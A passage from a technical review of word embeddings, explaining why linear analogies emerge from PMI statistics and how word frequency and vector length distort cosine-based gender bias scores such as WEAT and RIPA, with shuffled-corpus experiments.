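The shifted PMI and paraphrase explanations both start from vectors that reproduce the PMI table. With a realistic number of dimensions, vectors keep only parts of the table, and which parts they keep matters a great deal. In 2025 work on word2vec-like training, Karkada and colleagues compared five sets of 200-dimensional Wikipedia vectors on the Google analogy questions.

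| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| word2vec (SGNS) | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Direct least-squares fit to the simplified method's target | 66.3% |
| Least-squares fit to PMI with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% |

The PMI fit does so badly because pairs that almost never co-occur have extremely low PMI values, and a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity to fit them. The simplified method's target, which measures the gap between observed and expected counts, is always between −2 and 2.

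That target is also zero for every pair in a text without associations. Word frequencies alone therefore give the simplified method nothing to learn, yet it comes within three percentage points of word2vec. This is strong evidence that an embedding can solve analogies without using frequency ratios. Karkada and colleagues did not run the comparison with GloVe, where the frequency account has stronger theoretical support.

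They also found that, for each relation, the offsets of about 30 word pairs, such as *went* − *going* for verbs, behaved like random vectors with one shared component added. Most of this component lay in a few strong directions in the embedding. For verb tenses, many of these directions related to history or change over time.

As the number of dimensions grew, the vectors first captured the shared component and later mostly noise. Accuracy did not always fall when the added dimensions captured mostly noise. Words lie further apart in a space with more dimensions, so *Tokyo* can remain the nearest word to *Japan* + *Paris* − *France* even when the sum lands further from *Tokyo*.

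### Words as bundles of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain where a shared component could come from. They start from psychological research in which people describe words by listing features. In their model, each word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and the vocabulary has one word for every combination. These two attributes give *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*.

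A word's frequency is the product of the probabilities of its attributes. If a quarter of all word occurrences are royal and half are female, *queen* (royal and female) makes up 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the text, and *man* (neither) makes up 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

To get the co-occurrence count of two words, the model takes the count expected by chance and multiplies it by one factor for each attribute. For royalty, the factors are:

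| | Neighbour is royal | Neighbour is not royal |
|---|---|---|
| Word is royal | 1 + *s* | 1 − *qs* |
| Word is not royal | 1 − *qs* | 1 + *q*²*s* |

Here *s* is the strength of the attribute, from 0 to 1, and *q* is *p*/(1 − *p*). These factors keep the counts consistent with the word frequencies. Royal words appear near each other more often than chance predicts when *s* is above 0, but if *s* is 0, all four factors are 1 and royalty has no effect on a word's neighbours.

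PMI is a logarithm, so in this model it is a sum with one term for each attribute. *King* and *man* differ only in royalty. If we subtract their PMI values with any word *w*, the gender terms cancel and only the royalty term remains:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{king},w)-\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{man},w)=\begin{cases}\log\dfrac{1+s}{1-qs} & \text{if } w \text{ is royal}\\[2ex]\log\dfrac{1-qs}{1+q^2s} & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

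*Queen* and *woman* also differ only in royalty, so for every *w* their difference equals the one between *king* and *man*. Pennington and colleagues' condition therefore holds exactly, and so does the analogy. With *p* = 1/2 and *s* = 0.8, the difference is log(1.8/0.2) = 2.2 for royal neighbours and −2.2 for the rest.

The attributes also determine how many dimensions the vectors need. Korchinski and colleagues work through a case where both attributes have *p* = 1/2 and the vectors fit the observed count divided by the expected count, without the logarithm. In three dimensions, and leaving out a common factor of 2, the vectors are

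$$\begin{aligned}\textit{man}&=(1,-\sqrt{s_1},-\sqrt{s_2}) & \textit{king}&=(1,\sqrt{s_1},-\sqrt{s_2})\\ \textit{woman}&=(1,-\sqrt{s_1},\sqrt{s_2}) & \textit{queen}&=(1,\sqrt{s_1},\sqrt{s_2}),\end{aligned}$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of royalty and $s_2$ that of gender. *King* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* are both $(0, 2\sqrt{s_1}, 0)$. With only two dimensions, the last number disappears. *King* and *queen* then have the same vector, so the analogy has no unique answer.

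A fourth dimension would make the analogy less accurate because it represents the product of the two attributes. This product is positive for *man* and *queen* and negative for *king* and *woman*, so the dimension pushes the two offsets in opposite directions. Taking logarithms turns products into sums and removes such dimensions. In the model, analogies based on PMI then hold exactly once every attribute has its dimension, however strong or weak the attributes are.

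Korchinski and colleagues compared these predictions with vectors built from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, using the 19,544 Google questions. As in the model, accuracy rose as they added dimensions, and vectors based on logarithms did better than those based on raw ratios. With logarithms, accuracy levelled off at high dimensions. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, which keeps any value from falling below log 0.01 = −4.6. This probably explains why their vectors didn't fail as the plain PMI fit did in Karkada and colleagues' comparison.

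No real vocabulary has a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. To test whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues gave the model 12 attributes, deleted 85% of its words at random and multiplied each remaining count by a random factor. The deletions removed over 97% of the co-occurrence table, but the vectors still solved nearly all the analogies, because each attribute affects the counts of every word consistently while random errors mostly cancel out.

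The model agrees with the Wikipedia results in the general shape of the accuracy curves. Korchinski and colleagues did not assign attributes to real words or test the assumption that produces the parallelograms, that attributes affect a word's neighbours independently of one another. They acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as *bank*, do not fit the model, and that some attributes may form hierarchies.

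### Matching frequency ratios as a by-product

The model has a consequence that Korchinski and colleagues do not discuss. A word's frequency is a product of attribute probabilities, so two words that differ only in royalty have the frequency ratio

$$\frac{f_{king}}{f_{man}}=\frac{f_{queen}}{f_{woman}}=\frac{p}{1-p}=q.$$

Williams and Heidenreich suggest this pattern as an explanation of the analogy. In the model, the ratios and the offsets both match because each pair differs in the same attribute. But the ratios and offsets depend on different numbers, which we can vary separately.

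| Royalty setting | Frequency ratio, *king* to *man* and *queen* to *woman* | PMI difference for royal neighbours | PMI difference for other neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1/2, *s* = 0.8 | 1 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| *p* = 1/4, *s* = 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| *p* = 1/4, *s* = 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, *king* is a third as frequent as *man*, and *queen* is a third as frequent as *woman*. The ratios match exactly, but royalty has no effect on the neighbouring words, so *king* and *man* get the same SGNS word vector and the offset is zero. In the first row, royal words are as common as other words and the offset is large. If every attribute had *p* = 1/2, all words would be equally frequent, so every set of four words would have matching ratios, including sets that form no analogy.

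Frequency has some effect in the model because *p* changes the size of the PMI difference, as the first two rows show. This effect is the same for both pairs and is zero when *s* is 0. GloVe without additive terms, by contrast, would add log(1/3) = −1.10 to every product in the last two rows, so in the last row frequency alone would produce matching offsets.

Analogies can also hold when the frequency ratios do not match. The experiment proposed earlier would make *sister* ten times rarer by replacing most of its occurrences at random. The ratio involving *sister* would then no longer match the ratio between *man* and *woman*, but the optimal SGNS vectors would not change.

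If text resembles this model, frequency ratios could correlate with analogy accuracy even though neither causes the other. The earlier correlation of −0.54 between dissonance and accuracy across the BATS categories could arise this way, so it does not support a causal role for frequency.

Real words fit the frequency part of the model poorly, because the gender pairs in the Wikipedia counts do not all have the same frequency ratio. The part about neighbouring words could still be roughly right for these pairs, because PMI divides out the frequencies of the words.

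### Removing the defining pairs

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) concluded in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* that embeddings do not learn relations like the one between *king* and *queen* mainly from sentences that mention both words. When the researchers removed those sentences, the analogies still held.

This result rules out an explanation based on direct co-occurrence, but it does not distinguish between second-order association and frequency as explanations, because matching frequency ratios could also largely remain after the deletion. For example, if *king* occurs 1,000 times and *queen* 400 times, deleting 100 sentences with one of each changes their ratio only from 2.5 to 3.

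Korchinski and colleagues ran a more informative version of the test. They left the text unchanged and set the PMI values for a relation's word pairs to zero, as if those words co-occurred only by chance. Accuracy on the Wikipedia analogies barely fell. Frequency ratios are unlikely to explain that result, because PMI already divides them out. Frequency could still have some influence, since rare words have more pairs with a count of zero.

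The attribute model shows why the deletion matters so little. Eight attributes give 256 words and a table of 65,536 entries, and removing the gender pairs changes only 256 of those entries, one in each word's row. The gender pattern remains in the other entries because *king* differs from *queen* in how often it appears near every male or female word. In the measure Korchinski and colleagues use, the effect of the deletion grows with the square root of the vocabulary size (16 for 256 words), while the strength of the attribute patterns grows with the vocabulary size itself.

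The same thing happens with relations that are not yes-or-no attributes. Word vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, and vectors with 1,000 dimensions still formed the circle. (They left out *May*, which has other meanings.)

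In their explanation, many words have a season. *Ski* appears more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* the other way round. They model the probability that words *i* and *j* co-occur as

$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big],$$

where $t_i$ is the time of year when word *i* is most common and *K* depends only on the gap between the two times. Dividing by *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) to get the PMI removes both words' frequencies, so a month's place on the circle does not depend on how often people write about it. When Karkada and colleagues rebuilt the months' vectors with the help of a small set of other words, a handful of strongly seasonal ones was enough to restore the calendar order. The number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not restore it.

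## Why do cosine-based bias scores depend on frequency?

After exact SGNS training, the offset between two word vectors does not depend on how often the words occur. But bias scores usually compare cosines, which divide the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. If common and rare words have vectors of different lengths, this division makes the score depend on frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues make this argument in the first of two propositions about WEAT in their 2019 paper on undesirable associations.

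### Equal associations, unequal cosines

The argument needs a definition of an unbiased word that does not mention cosines. Ethayarajh and colleagues look at the table of numbers that the embedding fits, and call a scored word unbiased between two group words if its entries for them are equal. SGNS fits PMI, so *door* is unbiased between *he* and *she* if it makes up the same share of the neighbours of each. (For a method that fits raw log counts, the same definition demands equal counts. *Door* would then have to be 3.36 times as probable near *she* as near *he* to make up for the difference in their frequencies on Wikipedia.)

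As in their theorem about analogies, they assume that context vectors are λ times the word vectors. An unbiased word then has the same dot product, *D*, with the word vectors of *he* and *she*, and its simple bias score is

$$\frac{D}{\lVert u_w\rVert}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert u_{he}\rVert}-\frac{1}{\lVert u_{she}\rVert}\right).$$

According to Proposition 1, this is zero only if *he* and *she* are equally frequent, because squared vector length is a linear function of log frequency. Suppose the vector for *he* has length 2.0, the one for *she* has length 2.5, and every scored word has length 3.0. These numbers are invented:

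| Scored word | Dot product with *he* | Dot product with *she* | Cosine with *he* | Cosine with *she* | Score towards *he* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *door* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| *curtain* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| *gravel* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *carburettor* | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| *nurse* | 1.5 | 1.875 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first four words are unbiased by the definition, but only *gravel* scores zero. Proposition 1 does not account for this exception, in which a dot product of zero gives a cosine of zero whatever the lengths are. *Nurse* does lean towards *she*, but the difference in length hides it. Because the same mechanism can also conceal a bias, Proposition 1 does not support the conclusion by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

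*Carburettor* shows a further complication, which comes from the SGNS target of PMI minus log *k*. With five false neighbours, a word that co-occurs with *he* and *she* exactly as often as chance predicts has a target of −1.6 for both. A word's dot product with *he* or *she* reaches zero only if the two co-occur five times as often as chance predicts. One difference in length can therefore push some unbiased words towards *he* and others towards *she*, and subtracting a constant from every score would not correct this. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it follows from the proposition and the SGNS target.

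The effect should be small for most words. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, found that cosines between random words in Wikipedia vectors centred on zero, which is similar to the case of *gravel*. Common words are more susceptible. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* found that pairs of frequent words had the highest average cosines in all three methods it tested.

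Ethayarajh and colleagues think the problem often goes unnoticed in tests of gender because words such as *man* and *woman* occur about equally often in most corpora. On Wikipedia, however, *man* is 1.87 times as frequent as *woman*. Other sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, don't come in natural pairs.

Not everyone would call this a flaw. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) defines a word as biased if its average cosines with the groups differ. Under that definition, the simple score is zero exactly when the word is unbiased, and *door* in the table is biased. The disagreement is over whether a bias score should describe the angles between vectors or the text they were trained on. Anyone who uses the score as evidence about a society's prejudices needs it to describe the text.

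### Do frequent words have longer vectors?

Proposition 1 takes its link between length and frequency from two earlier works, which disagree about its direction.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, model a text as the product of a slowly drifting topic vector. A word becomes exponentially more probable the better its vector lines up with the current topic. A word with a long vector is very probable under some topics and very improbable under others, and because of the exponential the gains outweigh the losses. Averaged over all topics, this gives

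$$\log p(w)\approx\frac{\lVert u_w\rVert^2}{2d}-\text{constant},$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions. Frequent words therefore have *longer* vectors. The correlation between squared length and log frequency was 0.75 in vectors trained to fit this model on three billion words of Wikipedia. It was "much weaker" in the word2vec and GloVe vectors that Arora and colleagues trained for comparison.

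The other work, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, implies the opposite. If the context vector is λ times the word vector, then λ times a word's squared length is the word's dot product with its own context vector. An exact SGNS fit makes that product equal to the word's PMI with itself, minus log *k*. Write ρ for the share of a word's neighbours that are the same word, and assume that ρ is equal for all words. Then

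$$\lambda\lVert u_w\rVert^2=\log\rho-\log p(w)-\log k.$$

Squared length now falls as frequency rises. For *he* and *she*, the values of $\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2$ would differ by 1.21, the log of their frequency ratio, and *she* would have the longer vector.

Measurements suggest that frequency lengthens a word's vector, while varied contexts shorten it. Schakel and Wilson trained skip-gram vectors on about 29,000 theoretical physics abstracts and found that vector length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences, then fell. The names of months show the rise because they nearly always appear in the same context, the date of a conference. *April* (13 occurrences) had a length of 4.07, and *June* (73) had 5.95. *May* occurred 2,229 times, mostly as a verb in all sorts of sentences, and had a length of only 2.23. *The*, with 257,866 occurrences, had a length of 1.49.

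*Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* used artificial words to separate the effect of frequency from that of context. It randomly replaced each occurrence of a word such as *protestant* with one of a series of new tokens, each about half as frequent as the one before, so all the tokens had similar neighbours. The more frequent tokens had longer vectors. In a second experiment, the tokens were equally frequent but differed in the share of their occurrences placed at random in the text. Tokens with a larger random share had shorter vectors. Both experiments used CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to SGNS.

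In the first experiment, the vectors of two tokens made from the same word also pointed further apart the more their frequencies differed. Frequency can therefore affect a cosine even when all vectors have the same length, an effect that Proposition 1 does not include.

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, explain why varied contexts shorten a vector. For SGNS, they relate squared length to how far a word's neighbours differ from the corpus as a whole:

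$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid w)\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

The average PMI between a word and its neighbours was 0.04 for *the*, whose neighbours are almost a fair sample of all text, and 10.24 for *stenella*, a genus of dolphins. In vectors trained on 17 million words, this average accounted for 83% of the variation in squared length among words with more than 1,000 occurrences.

Rare words tend to have higher values, partly because they are more specialised and partly because of the sampling error that also inflates the mutual information of small texts. Vector length therefore reflects frequency, specialisation and sampling error together, and researchers cannot infer any one of them from length alone.

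The pattern may extend to later language models, such as BERT. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites a study which found that more frequent words tended to have shorter vectors in BERT.

Among common group words, the rarer word probably has the longer vector, contrary to the usual summary of Proposition 1 that length grows with frequency. The proposition holds whether length rises or falls with frequency, since it needs only unequal lengths. But equal frequency does not guarantee a score of zero, because equally common words can have vectors of different lengths. In the physics abstracts, *black* occurred 6,011 times and *dimensions* 5,953 times, but their vectors had lengths of 3.24 and 2.34. A scored word with the same positive dot product with both would have a cosine with *dimensions* 1.38 times as high as with *black*. An auditor who matched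 group words on frequency alone could therefore still find a difference between neutral words.

### An effect size of 2 from almost nothing

Proposition 2 shows how the WEAT effect size can magnify a small difference, including one that comes from vector length. The proposition itself does not involve frequency.

Take one scored word in each set, with simple scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. The top of the formula is $s_1-s_2$. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

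$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\tfrac12\lvert s_1-s_2\rvert}=\pm2.$$

The effect size is at its maximum in one direction or the other whenever the two scores differ, even slightly. In the invented table, *door* scores 0.05 and *curtain* scores 0.02. This difference comes entirely from the lengths of *he* and *she*, yet the effect size is 2. Schröder and colleagues point out that if the two scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined, although a sensible measure would indicate no bias.

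Ethayarajh and colleagues demonstrated the result with real vectors, comparing *door* with *curtain*:

| Group words | Difference in scores | Effect size | p-value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | *Door* is more male |
| *woman*, *man* | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | *Door* is more female |
| *girlish*, *boyish* | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |

The choice of group words could make *door* significantly more male or significantly more female than *curtain*. In another example, the effect size was 2 even though *dog* and *cat* differed by only 0.001 when compared against *womanly* and *manly*.

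The p-values are as uninformative as the effect sizes. WEAT computes them by reshuffling the scored words, and two words have only two arrangements, the original and the swap. Unless the two scores are equal, p can only be 0 or 0.5. It is 0 if the original difference is positive, because neither arrangement exceeds it, and 0.5 if the difference is negative, because the swap exceeds it.

Published tests use longer word lists, so Proposition 2 does not directly discredit them. Schröder and colleagues show that with longer lists, the effect size reaches its maximum only when all words in one set have the same score and all words in the other have the opposite score.

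They also show that WEAT can miss bias. If each set contains a neutral word and a word that leans strongly towards men, and the two leanings are equally strong, the sets have equal averages and the effect size is 0. WEAT tests whether two sets differ, so a score of 0 does not mean that their words are neutral.

### RIPA: keeping the dot product

If division by length causes the problem, one remedy is not to divide. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, RIPA, which projects the scored word's vector onto the direction between the group words without first scaling the vectors to length one. For one pair of group words *x* and *y*,

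$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w)=\frac{u_w\cdot(u_x-u_y)}{\lVert u_x-u_y\rVert}.$$

The denominator is the distance between the two group words, so it is the same for every scored word. With cosine similarity, each group word's dot product has its own divisor.

To see what the score measures in SGNS, replace the word vectors of *x* and *y* with their context vectors, using the constant λ. An exact fit then turns the dot products into PMI values, and log *k* cancels:

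$$u_w\cdot(u_x-u_y)=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(w,x)-\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)}{\lambda}=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}.$$

The distance in the denominator comes from the shifted PMI of the two group words. With $c=\log[p(x\mid x)\,p(y\mid y)]$, the result is

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}\,\sqrt{c-\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)}}\;\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}.$$

If *nurse* makes up 0.01% of the neighbours of *he* and 0.02% of the neighbours of *she*, the natural logarithm of the ratio is −0.69. If *he* were ten times as frequent but had the same kinds of neighbours, both percentages would stay the same. An unbiased word has equal percentages and scores zero, even if one group word is more common than the other.

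The frequencies still affect the factor in front. If *he* became ten times rarer by the same random replacement, its share of *she*'s neighbours would also fall to a tenth, and the shifted PMI would fall by 2.3. With the mean shifted PMI for family terms on Wikipedia (−11.2) and *c* = −1, every RIPA score would shrink by about 10%. A common factor can't give a neutral word a bias or change the ranking of words, but it does affect comparisons between corpora. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report this result, which is calculated here from the formula.

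The derivation also assumes that the program draws false neighbours in proportion to their frequency, but word2vec usually smooths those frequencies. Williams and Heidenreich's result implies that this smoothing adds 0.30 to the logarithm for *he* and *she* if the derivation uses the context vectors, but nothing if it starts from the word vectors. The two versions should agree if context vectors were proportional to word vectors, so smoothing breaks that assumption. An experiment would be needed to show how much of the 0.30 appears in actual RIPA scores.

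GloVe needs an additional condition. Its version of RIPA is the same factor multiplied by

$$\log\frac{p(x,w)}{p(y,w)}-a_x+a_y,$$

where $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the additive terms. The first part compares how often the *pairs* occur, so it includes the frequency ratio of the group words. That ratio cancels only if the additive terms differ by exactly its logarithm, 1.21 for *he* and *she*. Ethayarajh and colleagues rely on a conjecture that the additive terms equal the log counts. If the terms were a little off, every word would shift by the same amount towards one group.

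For several pairs of group words, RIPA uses the first principal component of their offsets, which is the direction along which the offsets vary most. Schröder and colleagues show how this can go wrong for an older score that uses the same kind of direction. Suppose two pairs have offsets (2, −4) and (2, 4). The offsets share the first coordinate, but the second varies more, so the principal component lies along the second. A word could then score as strongly biased along a direction in which the two offsets have opposite signs.

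Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that RIPA hardly depends on which pair defines the groups, because pairs that form exact analogies give the same direction. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this on 320 professions with ten gender pairs and the Google News vectors. They used each pair to label every profession male or female, then measured agreement between pairs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.42 for RIPA and 0.45 for the cosine score. *Surgeon* was labeled male with *she* and *he*, but female with *woman* and *man*. Only about a quarter of professions had the same label with all ten pairs.

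If RIPA removes the effect of the group words' frequencies and the pairs still disagree this much, those frequencies are probably not the main reason. *She* and *woman* appear in different kinds of sentences, and a profession can be close to one without being close to the other.

### What the proofs assume

A revised version of *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* states most of the conditions that the bias proofs inherit. Proposition 2 doesn't depend on any of these conditions because it follows from arithmetic alone.

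| Assumption | Purpose | Real SGNS vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors fit every target exactly | Turns dot products into PMI | A few hundred dimensions leave errors, which are larger for pairs with low counts |
| Word vectors and context vectors each span the whole space | Makes equal dot products imply equal vectors | Plausible, since there are far more words than dimensions |
| Each context vector is λ times the word vector | Turns the dot product of two word vectors into PMI | Impossible for a word that co-occurs with itself less than *k* times as often as chance |
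| Group words make up the same share of their own neighbours | Gives the distance between group words | In Wikipedia, a word's frequency correlates at 0.825 with its co-occurrences with itself, where there are any |
| False neighbours follow the word frequencies | Removes a frequency term | Word2vec uses an exponent of 0.75 |
| Squared length is linear in log frequency | Links length to frequency in Proposition 1 | Loosely true at best, with a slope that can have either sign |

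The third assumption matters most for bias scores because they compare word vectors with one another. Without it, a word with balanced neighbours may not have equal dot products with *he* and *she*, and neither Proposition 1 nor the derivation of RIPA holds. Even then, equal nonzero dot products still give different cosines when the vector lengths differ. Experiments on shuffled text can measure how large the resulting errors are.

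### From the corpus to the embedding

Because RIPA has a formula in terms of counts, Ethayarajh and colleagues could calculate the score each word would have if the vectors fitted the corpus exactly, and compare it with the actual score. They used SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia and averaged each word's score over ten gender pairs. Positive scores indicate a male association and negative scores a female one.

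The test had three groups of words. Gender-specific words, such as *queen* and *dad*, and stereotyped words, such as *nurse* and *architect*, came from the analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues collected. The third group, neutral words, was a random sample of other words that occur at least 10,000 times.

| Group | Number of words | Mean absolute score, corpus | Mean absolute score, embedding | Change |
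|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-specific | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Neutral | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

The change for neutral words could easily be chance (p = 0.84), but the other two changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001). *Nurse* went from −0.190 to −1.047 and *housekeeper* from −0.132 to −0.927. Some stereotyped words did not follow this pattern. *Doctor* moved closer to zero, from −0.135 to −0.059, and *architect* changed from slightly female (−0.063) to male (0.162).

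Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order association. The corpus score of *nurse* depends on how often it appears near the group words themselves. But *nurse* also shares many other neighbours with female words, and vectors with too few dimensions to fit every pair separately tend to place words with similar neighbours close together. The dot product of *nurse* with *she* can then exceed its target. A random neutral word doesn't share neighbours with either gender in this way, so its errors should be both positive and negative and roughly cancel across the group.

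This explanation came after the results, and they did not test it, for example by changing the number of dimensions. It fits the data better than an explanation based on the group words' frequency ratios. The ratio of *he* to *she* is the same for every scored word, so it would move all the scores in the same direction. But in the experiment, *queen* became more female (−0.365 to −0.826) and *king* more male (0.058 to 0.200).

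The size of the amplification is less certain than the table suggests, because the corpus scores depend on two constants. Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ to 1, the value they expected in practice, and *c* to −1, which gave the best match between the predicted and actual distances within the gender pairs. In the theory, each group word makes up some share of the words near it, and *c* is the log of the product of the two shares. A value of −1 would mean that about 61% of the words near *he* are also *he*, which is far too high, so *c* is a fitted number here rather than the quantity in the proof.

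With the distances matched in this way, the corpus scores are inversely proportional to λ. If λ were 0.5, they would all double. The stereotyped words would then average 0.506 in the corpus and 0.450 in the embedding, so the embedding would slightly reduce the bias instead of amplifying it. The contrast between the groups is a firmer finding because it does not depend on λ. At the original λ, the embedding's average is 2.3 times the corpus average for gender-specific words, 1.8 times for stereotyped words and 0.95 times for neutral ones.

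The frequency of the scored words could still contribute to the contrast. The neutral words all occur at least 10,000 times, but Ethayarajh and colleagues mention no minimum for the other two groups. If those groups include rarer words, their vectors are probably less accurate, and larger errors in either direction raise an average of absolute scores. RIPA is also proportional to the length of the scored word's vector, which varies with frequency and specialisation. Comparing each stereotyped word with neutral words of similar frequency would show whether either effect explains part of the contrast.

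## What happens to bias scores when text is shuffled or a word is made rarer?

The derivations describe vectors that fit their targets exactly, but real embeddings are trained on finite text for only a few passes. To see how frequency affects their scores, we need texts in which word frequencies and associations vary separately. Researchers in Buenos Aires made some by shuffling Wikipedia and others by deleting sentences that contain a particular word.

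### Shuffling Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues presented the first experiment at a conference in December 2022. It started from an odd pattern in two public embeddings. They scored the vocabulary for gender bias using eight female words (*female*, *woman*, *girl*, *sister*, *she*, *her*, *hers*, *daughter*) and eight male ones (*male*, *man*, *boy*, *brother*, *he*, *him*, *his*, *son*). In the GloVe embedding, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the word2vec embedding trained on Google News, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male, and less frequent words leaned slightly female.

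When they trained their own vectors on the English Wikipedia, frequent words again leaned male with both methods. Common words might really appear in more male contexts on Wikipedia. To rule this out, they moved every word in the corpus to a random position, which kept each word's frequency but removed associations such as that between *nurse* and *hospital*. They made five shuffled versions, trained both methods on each, and averaged each word's five scores. The vocabulary had 222,144 words, all with at least 100 occurrences.

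The male lean remained after the text was shuffled, and in both GloVe and SGNS it grew with the frequency of the scored word. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and very slightly male in SGNS. Valentini and colleagues measured the lean by dividing the mean score of each frequency group by the group's standard deviation. This effect size was large for words that occur about 10,000 times or more. By their counts, 11,840 words are that frequent, and they make up only 5% of the vocabulary but most of the running text.

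The effect sizes would be smaller in a single shuffled corpus. Averaging five scores reduces the random scatter between words but leaves the mean unchanged, so it can inflate the effect size (the mean divided by the scatter) by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. Averaging does not change the direction of the bias.

If SGNS exactly fit a text without associations, every word would have the same vector and a score of zero, so something in actual training must produce the lean. The frequency-ratios property does not describe the lean well either, because it would shift every word's score by the same amount. Here the size of the lean depends on the scored word, and in GloVe its direction does too.

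### A score that should be zero

For comparison, the researchers used a score that they compute from counts, without training any vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, define it as the difference between two PMI values. Let *A* be the set of female words and *B* the set of male words, and let *P*(*x* | *A*) be the share of the words near *A* that are the scored word *x*. Then

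$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,A)-\mathrm{PMI}(x,B)=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x)}-\log\frac{P(x\mid B)}{P(x)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}.$$

In a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, *nurse* makes up 3.7 times as large a share of the words near female words as of the words near male words. Its score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.32. Under idealised conditions, RIPA estimates this logarithm from SGNS vectors, up to a constant factor.

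In the 2021 Wikipedia corpus, the male words occur 24.8 million times and the female words 8.4 million times, so the male words have about three times as many neighbours. But if words are independent, the neighbours of each set are a fair sample of the whole text, so *P*(*x* | *A*) and *P*(*x* | *B*) both equal *P*(*x*). The score is the log of their ratio, so it is log 1 = 0 whatever the frequencies of *x*, *A* and *B*.

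The measured scores came close to this. Valentini and colleagues found that scores did not clearly depend on frequency in either the real or the shuffled text, although the average score leaned slightly male at every frequency.

Small counts can explain part of that skew. With a context window of ten words on each side, a word that occurs 100 times has about 2,000 neighbours. In shuffled text, about 10 of them would be female group words and 29 would be male ones. Random variation in a count lowers the average of its logarithm by roughly one over twice the count, which is 0.05 for the female words and 0.02 for the male words. This shifts the score by 0.03 towards men on average. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the error is a hundred times smaller, so it cannot explain a skew among frequent words. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the score reflects the difference in frequency between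 the male and female words, but they do not show how.

Rare words also have more scattered scores. The standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{F_{A,x}}+\frac{1}{F_{B,x}}},$$

where the two counts show how often *x* occurs near each set. In the example, it is 0.37 for the word with 100 occurrences and 0.04 for the one with 10,000. An individual rare word can therefore get a high score by chance, even though the average for rare words is close to zero.

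The score does reflect gender associations in real text. In the 2021 study, it correlated at 0.69 with women's share of occupations, compared with 0.71 for both SGNS and GloVe. Its correlation with the share of women among people with each androgynous first name was 0.78, compared with 0.75 for both embeddings. But the score measures only first-order association, so it doesn't capture a word's similarity to female words when the two don't appear together.

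### How SGNS and GloVe arrange words without associations

The group's second paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, looks at the vectors themselves. Pairs of frequent words had high cosines in models trained on shuffled text with SGNS, GloVe or FastText, a version of word2vec that builds vectors partly from the spelling of words. In SGNS, rare words were more spread out and had lower cosines with one another.

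A simple model connects these cosines to the bias scores. It is a simplification made here and not one that the researchers propose. Suppose every SGNS vector combines a direction shared by all words with a random part of its own, and let *g* be the word's cosine with the shared direction. If the random parts are unrelated, the cosine between two words is the product of their *g* values. The bias score towards women is then

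$$g_x\,(\bar g_A-\bar g_B),$$

where $\bar g_A$ and $\bar g_B$ are the averages for the female and male words. If these are 0.90 and 0.95, a frequent word with *g* = 0.95 scores −0.048 and a rare word with *g* = 0.30 scores −0.015. Every word leans male, and frequent words lean furthest, as in the SGNS results.

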